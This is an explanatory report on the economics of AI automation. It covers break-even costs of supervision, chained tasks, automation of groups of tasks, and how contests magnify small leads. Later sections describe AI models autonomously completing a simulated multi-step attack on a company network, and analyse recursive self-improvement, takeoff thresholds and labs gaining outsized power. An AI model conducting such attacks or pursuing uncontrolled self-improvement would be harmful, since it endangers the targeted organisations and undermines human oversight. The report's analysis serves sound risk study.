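If an AI system succeeds 60 percent of the time, the tax firm should pay up to $45 an attempt for it. Suppose such a system costs $80 an attempt and its price halves every year. The firm doesn't use it at $80, but saves $5 a return at $40, $25 at $20, and $35 at $10. The saving can never exceed $45, because even if the AI were free, the firm would still have to pay for checks and failures.

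A lower price does not bring autonomy any closer either. The firm pays for each attempt whether or not anyone checks the result, so the cost of an attempt does not appear in the formula for the supervision threshold. A price war among AI companies could therefore spread supervised AI very widely without removing the supervisors.

Banerjee and Singh cite data showing that the price of running language models has fallen rapidly, but unevenly across tasks. They separate this running cost from the cost of training, which a developer pays once and can spread over many users. A $10 million training cost works out to $10,000 per user with 1,000 users, and $100 per user with 100,000. A system can therefore become cheaper simply because more firms use it, if its developer passes the saving on.

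However, the price of AI also depends on what else it could do. In Garicano's model, when there isn't enough computing power to do every valuable task, firms bid up its price until it equals the value of what AI can produce alone. People then keep their jobs, because their work saves expensive computing. Firms can also create new tasks for AI by specifying a need clearly, supplying the data and arranging to verify the result. He calls the expense of this a "packaging cost". If AI solves 80 percent of tasks worth $100 each, it produces $80 per task on average. If packaging a task costs $30, firms keep creating tasks until computing power costs $50 a task. If packaging costs $80 or more, they stop, and computing power can become so abundant that its price falls to zero. Garicano concludes that most people would be replaced, as horses were, only if AI is autonomous, computing power exceeds the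 available tasks, and new tasks are too expensive to create.

An AI system's running costs may also rise faster with the length of the task than a person's do, because a model that works in many steps may have to process an ever longer record of its earlier steps. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a check costs $15 for each hour of work, while the AI system's cost rises with the square of the task's length, from $5 for one hour to $20 for two and $45 for three. At 60 percent success, AI saves money on any task shorter than nine hours. At nine hours, the attempt costs $405, the check $135 and the failures an average of $360, for a total of $900, the same as a person.

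If the price of AI halves, the limit doubles to 18 hours. Longer tasks therefore pass their break-even points later than shorter ones, and later still if success rates also fall with length. Dividing the work into nine one-hour tasks would reduce the firm's cost from $900 to $540, provided that somebody can check each hour's work separately.

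## Linked steps: when work is handed over in blocks

Most jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. A data scientist might define a business question, find the data, build an analysis, draft a report and present it. A mistake in the data spoils every later step. If AI does only the analysis, a person has to explain what is needed and check the result before anyone writes the report. If AI also drafts the report, the person may be able to skip that check. Whether AI is worth using for one step therefore depends on whether a person or AI does the neighbouring steps, a factor missing from the break-even rule for a single task.

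*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that arranges a sequence of linked steps to minimise its spending on workers' time. In this model, smooth progress in AI can lead the firm to reorganise several steps at once.

### One check for several steps

In the model, a person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI does the work and nobody checks it directly. Automated steps occur only within a chain, a run of consecutive steps that AI completes before a person checks the last one.

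AI succeeds at a step with probability

q = aᵈ,

where a is the general quality of AI, between 0 and 1, and d is how difficult the step is for AI. If a is 0.9, AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at a step of difficulty 1, but only 31 percent of the time at a step of difficulty 11.

When an attempt fails, the worker has AI try again. If prompting AI and checking its work take t minutes, an augmented step takes t ÷ q minutes on average. A chain takes

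t for the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

because every step has to succeed but the worker makes only one check per attempt.

As a result, AI can end up doing a step that a person does better. The paper gives an example with three steps, here with its units of time as minutes:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt and check | AI success rate | AI on this step alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
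| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decided each step separately, a person would do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a row, it succeeds only about one time in four, but each attempt takes four minutes of the worker's time, so the average is 15.6 minutes. The firm gives AI the second step, even though AI usually fails at it, because that step comes between two others that the firm wants to hand over together.

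The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

### What happens as AI improves

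Demirer and colleagues also work through a two-step example, which could describe an insurance office. A clerk first decides whether a policy covers a claim, which takes 6 minutes and is hard for AI (d = 11). The clerk then writes to the customer, which takes 8 minutes and is easy for AI (d = 1). Prompting AI and checking a letter take 4 minutes.

Doing both steps by hand takes 14 minutes. If AI writes the letter, the average is 6 + 4 ÷ a minutes. If AI does both steps and the clerk checks only the letter, the average is 4 ÷ a¹² minutes. Using AI for the decision with a separate check is never the fastest plan.

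| AI quality (a) | Both by hand | AI writes the letter | AI does both | Fastest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 14 | 16.0 | over 200,000 | by hand |
| 0.50 | 14 | 14.0 | over 16,000 | by hand or AI letter |
| 0.70 | 14 | 11.7 | 289 | AI letter |
| 0.90 | 14 | 10.4 | 14.2 | AI letter |
| 0.924 | 14 | 10.3 | 10.3 | AI letter or AI for both |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.2 | 7.4 | AI for both |
| 1.00 | 14 | 10.0 | 4.0 | AI for both |

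With the fastest plan in each row, the time per claim stays at 14 minutes until a reaches 0.5, then falls slowly to 10.3 and quickly to 4. It never jumps, because the old and new plans take equally long at each switch.

The clerk's work does change abruptly. Just below 0.924, the clerk spends six minutes deciding each claim and 4.3 minutes on the letter. Just above it, the clerk stops deciding claims and spends all 10.3 minutes prompting AI and checking letters. At 0.924, AI gets only 42 percent of the decisions right, and a person would still be the better choice for deciding claims if each decision had to be checked separately.

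The gain from further improvement also jumps at the second switch. Before it, raising a by 1 percent saves about 1 percent of the 4.3 minutes spent on letters. After it, the same improvement saves about 12 percent of the whole 10.3 minutes, because it raises the success rate of both steps and the hard step is very sensitive to quality. In the paper's formulas, the gain per unit of quality goes from 4 ÷ a² to 48 ÷ a¹³, or from about 4.7 to 134, roughly a 29-fold rise.

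Suppose that AI's failure rate at letters starts at 50 percent and halves every year. The average claim takes 14 minutes at the start and 11.3, 10.6, 8.7, 5.9 and 4.8 minutes in the next five years. The yearly savings are 2.7, 0.8, 1.9, 2.8 and 1.0 minutes. A manager who looked at the second year's saving might conclude that AI would save little more time, but the savings rise again in the third and fourth years.

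Demirer and colleagues prove a similar result for workflows of any length. While one plan remains the best, each further improvement in AI is worth less than the last. When a different plan becomes the best, the value of a further improvement never falls and usually jumps. They compare this with steam engines and electricity, which brought modest benefits at first and had their full effect only after firms reorganised production around them.

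### How much depends on the check

The insurance example works only if the clerk can tell from the letter whether AI decided the claim correctly. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. They point out that chains could still save time if each extra step added a little checking time. But the second switch depends heavily on how much is added. It would move from 0.924 to about 0.957 if checking the decision along with the letter took 6 minutes instead of 4. If checking both took 10 minutes, the chain would break even only once AI was perfect.

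The model also assumes that each new attempt succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones, which METR's results make doubtful. If AI always fails on the same claims, retrying is useless, and the clerk has to do those claims by hand after checking AI's work once. The first switch would stay at 0.5, but the second would move to about 0.95. The gain from better AI would still rise sharply there, but 12-fold instead of 29-fold.

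### When jobs change as well

The example so far has one clerk doing every step that AI doesn't. Given more time, a firm can also divide the steps differently between its workers. If it gives each worker fewer steps, it doesn't have to pay for skills that a worker rarely uses. But every division adds a hand-over, in which one person must explain to another what they have done. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board on a professor's pay, because finding someone lower-paid mid-lecture would cost more than it saved.

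In their model, a worker's cost is

pay for all the skills in the job × (working time + hand-over time).

In their example, three tasks take one, two and two hours and need skills worth $30, $10 and $20 an hour. Handing over the work takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. Using a separate worker for each task would cost $185, while giving the first two tasks to one person lowers the total to $180.

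Now suppose AI takes over the first task, and the skill needed to check its work gradually becomes cheaper while checking takes the same amount of time. When that skill is worth $20 an hour, both arrangements cost $145. Below that, three workers are cheaper, so the firm splits the combined job in two. As before, the work is reorganised suddenly without a jump in cost.

Firms may also combine jobs. AI can make a broad job cheaper by reducing the skill it needs, but it can also make hand-overs cheaper, which favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will broaden or narrow. Gans finds that a job tends to split when standard interfaces connect the machine to the rest of the work, but can widen when the operator needs to know the surrounding work to use the machine well.

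### Evidence from real workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people already use AI on neighbouring steps. They took tasks from the O\*NET catalogue and used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models to identify those people were using AI for, which came to about 13 percent. O\*NET does not list tasks in order, so they had another language model put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence.

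They also used a collection of 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had recorded in order. The collection has no data on AI use, so the researchers matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4 percent counted as done by AI.

In both datasets, steps done by AI formed longer runs than in a thousand random shuffles of the steps. The runs were still short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, so most were a single step.

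The researchers then compared similar O\*NET tasks in different occupations. After they allowed for differences between occupations or types of task, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after. AI use two steps away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

The researchers also tested whether people use less AI where the steps suited to it are scattered. In the business processes, for a given share of suitable steps, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share done by AI. They found no clear effect in O\*NET. They suggest that the test works better where people have recorded the real order of the steps, which is reasonable, but the business data have weaker information on AI use.

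The researchers acknowledge that these associations do not show that using AI for one step causes its use in the next. Neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways that the comparisons don't account for. The conversation records also don't show whether a person checked the work between two steps, which would make them two separate uses of AI rather than a chain. None of the tests follows a workflow over time as AI improves, so the sudden reorganisations remain a prediction.

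### When tasks share a worker's time

A firm may also automate a group of tasks that are not next to each other. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) multiplies together the qualities of a worker's tasks, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. Michael Kremer introduced this kind of model in 1993 and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Gans and Goldfarb add a limit on the worker's time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

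Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the calculation. If a worker divides h hours equally among n tasks and machines take over k of them, the value of the work is proportional to

mᵏ × (b × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where m is the quality of the machine's work and b is the quality that the worker adds to a task per hour.

Suppose a consultant splits an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. Each task then has a quality of 1, and the work is worth $100. A machine can do any of the tasks at the same quality for $150. The consultant's pay is the same in every case, so the table omits it.

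| Tasks automated | Consultant's hours per remaining task | Value of the work | Value minus machine costs | The same, with machines 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 2⅔ | $237 | $87 | $111 |
| 2 | 4 | $400 | $100 | $184 |
| 3 | 8 | $400 | −$50 | $82 |

Automating one task loses money but automating two breaks even, so as the machines improve, the firm goes straight from automating none to automating both. The value of the work jumps from $100 to $400, though at first the extra $300 all goes to pay for the machines. If the machines then get 10 percent better, the firm gains $84.

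These numbers are based on the generous assumptions that doubling the time spent on a task makes it twice as good and that customers will pay four times as much for the result. If doubling the time improved each remaining task by only 20 percent, automating two tasks would raise the value of the work to $144, far too little to cover $300 of machine costs. The model is most convincing for jobs in which people are short of time for something important. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans mentions a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can give more care to strategy.

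Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. But automating the last task removes the need for the worker. Imas argues that a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a job's only remaining task than automating one of twenty. A reader of his essay concluded that such workers could become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs.

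That could happen to employment, but the firm's net value wouldn't necessarily jump as well. As with the hotel's night clerk and the passport scanner, the firm gains a lot at once only if the missing piece arrives at a price well below the most it would have paid. The firm can also anticipate the last task and may start investing in it earlier.

*Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) gives another reason why the first machines in a group may add little. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. An auditor, for example, might keep checking routine accounts by hand to stay good at spotting unusual ones, even though a machine could do the routine work. Once machines can spot the unusual accounts too, the auditor no longer needs the practice, and the firm can automate the routine checks as well.

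### Uneven skills

In these models, a firm hands over several steps together because that is cheaper. In some jobs, the machine has to take over everything or nothing. The uneven skills argument applies to those jobs. AI Impacts illustrates it with a jump in bicycle safety when self-driving cars become common.

The size of the jump depends on how long the strong skill keeps improving before the weak one is good enough. Suppose that computers become as good as drivers at noticing bicycles, and that the number they miss then halves every two years. If the last skill they need for driving takes another ten years, by then they will miss one bicycle for every 32 that a driver misses.

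Drivers could benefit from much of that improvement sooner, as they already do from computer navigation. For example, a device that warned them about bicycles could spread the gain over the ten years. AI Impacts concedes that combining drivers with such aids is less efficient than a fully integrated system, so some of the gain may still not come until the system is fully integrated.

AI Impacts also argues that uneven skills are not unique to AI. One kind of process often replaces another, so if this effect regularly produced large discontinuities, they should not be rare. However, it says it may have missed some cases, because they can look like the first appearance of something new or involve qualities that are hard to measure.

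AI Impacts makes an exception for speed, because a driver who is still steering can't react as quickly as a computer, even with a computer's help. Automatic emergency braking achieves the computer's reaction speed only by letting it apply the brakes by itself. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits the exception well, since an aeroplane couldn't make a ship any faster.

In office work, the time people take to check a machine's output limits how fast the work gets done. Suppose AI prepares a tax return in ten seconds and an accountant takes ten minutes to check it. However fast the AI becomes, a checked return takes at least ten minutes. When the firm stops checking, the wait falls to ten seconds, even if the average cost of a return stays the same. Most clients would hardly care about those ten minutes, but the same delay could decide whether a firm bidding against rivals wins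 a contract.

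## Contests and feedback loops: where a small lead changes the outcome

If the human-competition threshold is sharp anywhere, it should be sharp in contests, because only the difference between the two sides counts. A bid that arrives ten minutes after the deadline, for example, is worth nothing. Ordinary work has value even when somebody else does better, so a tax return that takes ten minutes longer than a rival's is still worth almost as much to the client.

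### What a rating gap is worth

In chess, Elo ratings turn the gap between two players into an expected score, which counts a win as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400)).

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 382 | 90% |
| 800 | 99% |

Andy Jones uses chess as well as horses to argue that steady progress makes machines suddenly equal to people. He writes that chess computers improved by 50 Elo points a year, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against them in 2000 and lose 90 percent ten years later. But by the Elo formula, the grandmaster would have to go from 382 points ahead to 382 behind, which would take about 15 years at that rate. In ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 90 percent to only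 34 percent.

Draws make the change even slower. A grandmaster who wins 90 percent of games and draws the rest scores 95 percent, which requires a lead of about 512 points. Reversing that result would take over 20 years.

Progress was not steady, which could help explain Jones's reversal. The 2008 jump that AI Impacts found, equal to four years of ordinary progress, fell in the middle of his decade. Adding it to ten ordinary years gives about 700 points, nearly enough for the reversal. But new hardware caused part of the jump, and Jones's average of 50 points a year may already include it. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives a much slower rate, roughly 450 points in the 18 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. At that rate, the reversal would take about 30 years. However, Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, so progress on ordinary computers was faster.

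The dates also depend on the grandmaster. Suppose computers matched the world's best player in 2006 and gained 50 rating points a year. The best player's expected score against them would have been 85 percent in 2000 and 24 percent in 2010. A grandmaster rated 300 points lower would already have been level with the computers in 2000, and would have scored about 5 percent by 2010. Both players' expected scores fall a great deal over the ten years, but they fall gradually, without a sudden reversal in any one year.

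### Why winning is a sharper threshold than producing

Luck matters less over a long match than in a single game, so a small advantage usually decides the match. If there are no draws and the games are independent, a player who wins 60 percent of single games wins a 101-game match about 98 percent of the time. A machine's rating has to rise by only about 90 points to lift its chance of winning such a match from 10 to 90 percent. At the rate Jones gives, that takes less than two years, compared with 15 years for the same change in a single game. His description of a sudden reversal is therefore much more accurate for long matches than for single games.

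In production, people can also use a machine that is worse than they are, as the tax firm did by checking the machine's returns and redoing the ones that failed. In a contest, an opponent won't wait while people correct the machine's mistakes. A weak system may therefore be useless in a contest until it nearly matches the other side. Each improvement is then worth a great deal until the system wins nearly every time.

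A small lead can quickly change who wins, but the combined gain to both sides may be tiny because the winner's prize is mostly the loser's loss. If a firm takes a $1 million contract from a rival whose costs are $1,000 higher, the contract may transform the firm's fortunes, but the economy saves only $1,000.

Losing every contest doesn't always make people redundant, either. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives ratings above 3600 for the best chess programs, against a human record of 2882. If those ratings are comparable, the record holder could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against such a program. Yet chess has become far more popular since a computer beat Kasparov. Chess fans mostly want to watch people play, whereas the buyer of a missile defence system cares only about which system defends better.

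### A simulated attack on a company network

Computer security is a contest with higher stakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

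If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one independent chance at each, it would need a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step to finish three runs in ten, and about 98.4 percent to finish six in ten. An extra two percentage points or so per step would double the number of completed attacks, much as small gains per line had a large effect on the share of correct invoices. The improvement is larger when measured by the failure rate per step, which would fall by more than half.

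The assumption that all steps are equally hard is crude. It implies that Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about two runs in ten, but it finished none. Some steps are probably much harder than others, so a model that learns to get past one of them may suddenly be able to finish. Models can also retry a step while their computing budget lasts, and AISI found that they got further with larger budgets. With only ten runs of each version, chance may explain part of the difference between three and six.

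Mythos Preview was much closer to trend on general measures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports outside estimates that put it on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months, which would be a jump of about four months beyond the trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to tasks in which a model acts on its own. AISI calculates that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time of METR's 80 percent time horizon only from 4.2 to 4 months.

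The long chain of steps explains only part of the result. In AISI's separate set of shorter security tasks, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. AI probably improved faster at hacking than in general, and the 32-step attack magnified the improvement. AISI does not yet know whether the two models are a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

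The network also had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Under the equal-steps assumption, a defender who stopped one step in twenty would reduce the share of completed attacks from 60 percent to about 12 percent. Over a long chain of steps, small improvements in defence affect the outcome as much as small improvements in attack.

### From winning contests to holding power

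If a slight advantage is enough to win, whoever has the best AI might win one contest after another before anybody catches up, using the proceeds of each to prepare for the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI developers separated by relatively small gaps in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

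People usually reply that rivals have almost equally good systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows four leading American companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic was first with 1,503 points, OpenAI was fourth with 1,481, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. If these points work like Elo points, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time, and to DeepSeek's 61 percent of the time. Anthropic's lead on AISI's simulated network did not last long either, because GPT-5.5 soon finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs as well.

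Defenders benefit from the same progress. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find weaknesses, which lets them make repairs before an attack. This protects only organisations that have access to the models and fix the weaknesses they find.

A small gap on a leaderboard can also hide a large difference in ability. Two models may get similar votes because both answer everyday questions well, even if one is far better at difficult tasks. Even a small advantage can decide a long contest, since a side with a 53 percent chance of winning each independent round has about a 97 percent chance of winning the majority of a thousand rounds.

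How much a lead matters depends largely on how long it lasts compared with the contest. A three-month lead matters little in a ten-year commercial rivalry, where factories, customers and allies also count, but it could decide a cyberattack that is over in a weekend. The lead might also grow if its holder can use AI to build better AI.

### Chain reactions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this possibility in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use nuclear fission as their model of a threshold effect. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms.

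The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is 0.5, a single neutron leads to half a neutron on average in the next generation, then a quarter, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k),

as long as k is less than 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. At exactly 1 the reaction continues at a constant level, and above 1 it grows by itself until something stops it. Adding a little more uranium can move k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it.

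The effect of feedback is already large before k reaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the total five times as large without starting a runaway reaction. And just above 1, growth is slow at first:

| k | Total after 10 generations | Total after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 99 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | over 14,000 |

For the first ten generations, an observer could hardly tell the two reactions apart. With k at 1.01, the reaction takes about 70 generations to double in size. The time this takes depends on the length of a generation, which is a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb but could be months in AI development.

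Yudkowsky and Soares believe that intelligence has at least one threshold like this. Human brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet only humans have travelled to the moon. Critics often reply that natural selection did not specifically favour engineering skill, whereas AI developers measure useful skills and work to improve them at every stage. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are. They say their wider argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on a sudden takeoff, but that the possibility of one is a reason to act early.

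### When AI does AI research

AI research differs from a lump of uranium in that the easiest discoveries may come first, so later ones take more work. AI could take over every research job and still not produce a runaway, if research became harder faster than AI became better at it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

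r × e × s > 1.

In this condition,

- r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, where greater efficiency means that a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train;
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point;
- s is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1. They put s at about 6.5, which means one more ECI point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, and therefore about 15 percent more research effort. If a model that is one point better makes research at least 15 percent more productive, each improvement is enough to produce the next.

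Nobody has measured e properly, so the researchers make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

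In terms of the chain reaction, 9 percent out of the required 15 corresponds to a k of about 0.6. If k stayed constant, feedback would eventually make algorithmic progress about two and a half times as fast. That would be a major acceleration, but progress would still depend on growth in human effort.

### How near is the threshold?

The 9 percent could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Research also needs more than labour. If human work accounts for a third of research effort, making that work four times as productive raises the total by only about 59 percent, or 3 percent per point.

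However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. Suppose that AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive six points ago and four times as productive now. That would be a gain of about 18 percent a point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true gain per point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

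Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Two of its measures appear in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day to Anthropic's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of Anthropic's comparisons, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. In chess, that increase would be a gain of 100 rating points.

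Neither figure gives the value of e. Eight times as much code is not eight times as much progress, and people have to review it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review had taken a fifth of the time, work would go at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Anthropic believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people set the direction. Its timeline gives no date for the stage the company calls "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves.

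*Monday AI Radar #12* says that "the intelligence explosion has begun", because AI is meaningfully accelerating its own development. The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for an explosion. AI can accelerate its own development considerably with k at 0.6, but Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in a finite time. Jack Clark of Anthropic makes a different claim, giving a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its successor alone. Each further improvement might still be harder for such a system than the last.

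The more substantial disagreement is over what might slow the loop. New algorithms may need larger experiments, and data centres take time to build. AI may also help with only part of the problem. If training a model has two necessary stages that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them, making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a hundred times cheaper reduces the total only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other stage too. They also think the acceleration could be confined to skills whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, and have little effect on the rest of the economy.

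### What crossing it would look like

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what happens on either side of the threshold. He defines a reproduction number for AI research that plays the part of k:

R = (χ × a) ÷ σ.

Here, *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If an improvement could make research 30 percent more productive, half of that gain survives, and research becomes 10 percent harder, R is (0.30 × 0.5) ÷ 0.10, or 1.5.

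In the simplest version of the model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress does not prove whether AI has crossed the threshold. The time between models also limits how fast improvements can compound. If an improvement takes six months to feed back into research and R is 1.1, its effect takes at least about 3.6 years to double, whatever the budget.

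Burtsev also simulates several strengths of feedback, with made-up thresholds for AGI and for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He set up the scenario without feedback so that AGI arrives 24 years after 2026. He does not present any of the results as forecasts. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

| Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
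|---|---|---|
| no feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the scenario where R barely exceeds 1, there is no obvious takeoff when it passes 1, and it falls below 1 again well before AGI. The very short transition occurs only when feedback is strong. Even then, R eventually falls because research gets harder, although a major discovery could start another period of self-sustaining growth.

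Stronger feedback could also make a small lead more important. If two laboratories follow the same path three months apart and a measure of capability doubles every year, the leader is 19 percent ahead on that measure. If the measure doubles every three months, the leader is 100 percent ahead. In a contest with many rounds, even a 19 percent advantage could be decisive.

Whether the laboratories stay three months apart depends partly on how much they learn from each other. In Burtsev's simulation of secretive laboratories, whose discoveries rarely spread, capabilities gradually diverge. Exchange spreads the gains, but it also strengthens the feedback. If each improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at its only rival, neither could sustain growth alone, but together they have a multiplication factor of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulation of open exchange,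 the field goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the secretive laboratories, even though every laboratory starts below the threshold and total effort is a fifth lower.

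## From single tasks to the whole economy

In most of the economy, people can work alongside AI, which they can rarely do in the middle of a fast contest. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that AI's impact shouldn't have too many thresholds, because people will always fill in whatever AI can't do. He was replying to Yudkowsky in a written conversation in late 2021 about whether AI's effects would arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky had said that complicated systems often contain thresholds, such as the arrival of communication or culture among early humans, and that people imagine AI's future as one smooth curve only because they don't know the details yet. Ngo thought culture had arrived abruptly because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from.

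Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person one day, and AI does its share almost instantly. When AI can do five of the tasks, the project takes 95 days, and when it can do 15, the project takes 85. The early stages are gradual because people fill the gaps AI leaves, and there is no single day on which AI takes over. The final stages may not be gradual, because the same amount of progress then shortens the project by a much larger proportion. Going from 90 tasks to 95 halves the project from ten days to five, and once AI can do the last five, there is no wait for people at all.

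Yudkowsky accepted much of Ngo's point but drew almost the opposite conclusion. He expected little effect on gross domestic product (GDP) until AI was powerful enough to bypass human economies. Before then, he thought, people would build mostly human industries with one thing added by AI, take the profits and not attempt anything more ambitious. On this view, gap-filling keeps the impact small as long as AI needs people.

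The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that weaker AI would have large effects before anyone built a system that could transform the world. With many developers competing, somebody should build a slightly worse system first, and people would already be using it to change a great deal. His test for gradual change is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his gradual scenario would be extremely fast by historical standards.

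### How sharp decisions add up to a smooth curve

Even if each user switches to AI abruptly, total use can rise gradually. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1966 how this could work, using the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved wages on every acre, so it paid only on farms with more grain than

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ saving per acre.

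David calculated that the break-even point in the American Midwest fell from about 46 acres to about 35 in the 1850s, as reapers became cheaper relative to harvest labour.

In an invented example, a reaper costs $24 a year and saves 50 cents an acre, so it pays for itself on farms with more than 48 acres of grain. If wages rise and the saving grows to 60 cents and then 80, the break-even point falls to 40 acres and then 30. In a county where 100 farms have more than 48 acres, 250 have more than 40 and 500 have more than 30, the number of reapers goes from 100 to 250 to 500. The county adopts reapers gradually, even though each farmer switches in a single day, because farms differ in size.

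If every farm had exactly 40 acres, all the farmers might buy reapers in the same week, when the saving reached 60 cents an acre. The number of reapers would jump, but total savings would have only a kink, like the tax firm's.

Alan Olmstead later objected that farmers often shared reapers or hired a neighbour who owned one, so a small farm could use a reaper without buying one. AI companies make sharing even easier by charging for each use. A firm with two employees can pay the same price per task as a bank, so a firm's size matters less for using AI than a farm's size did for using reapers.

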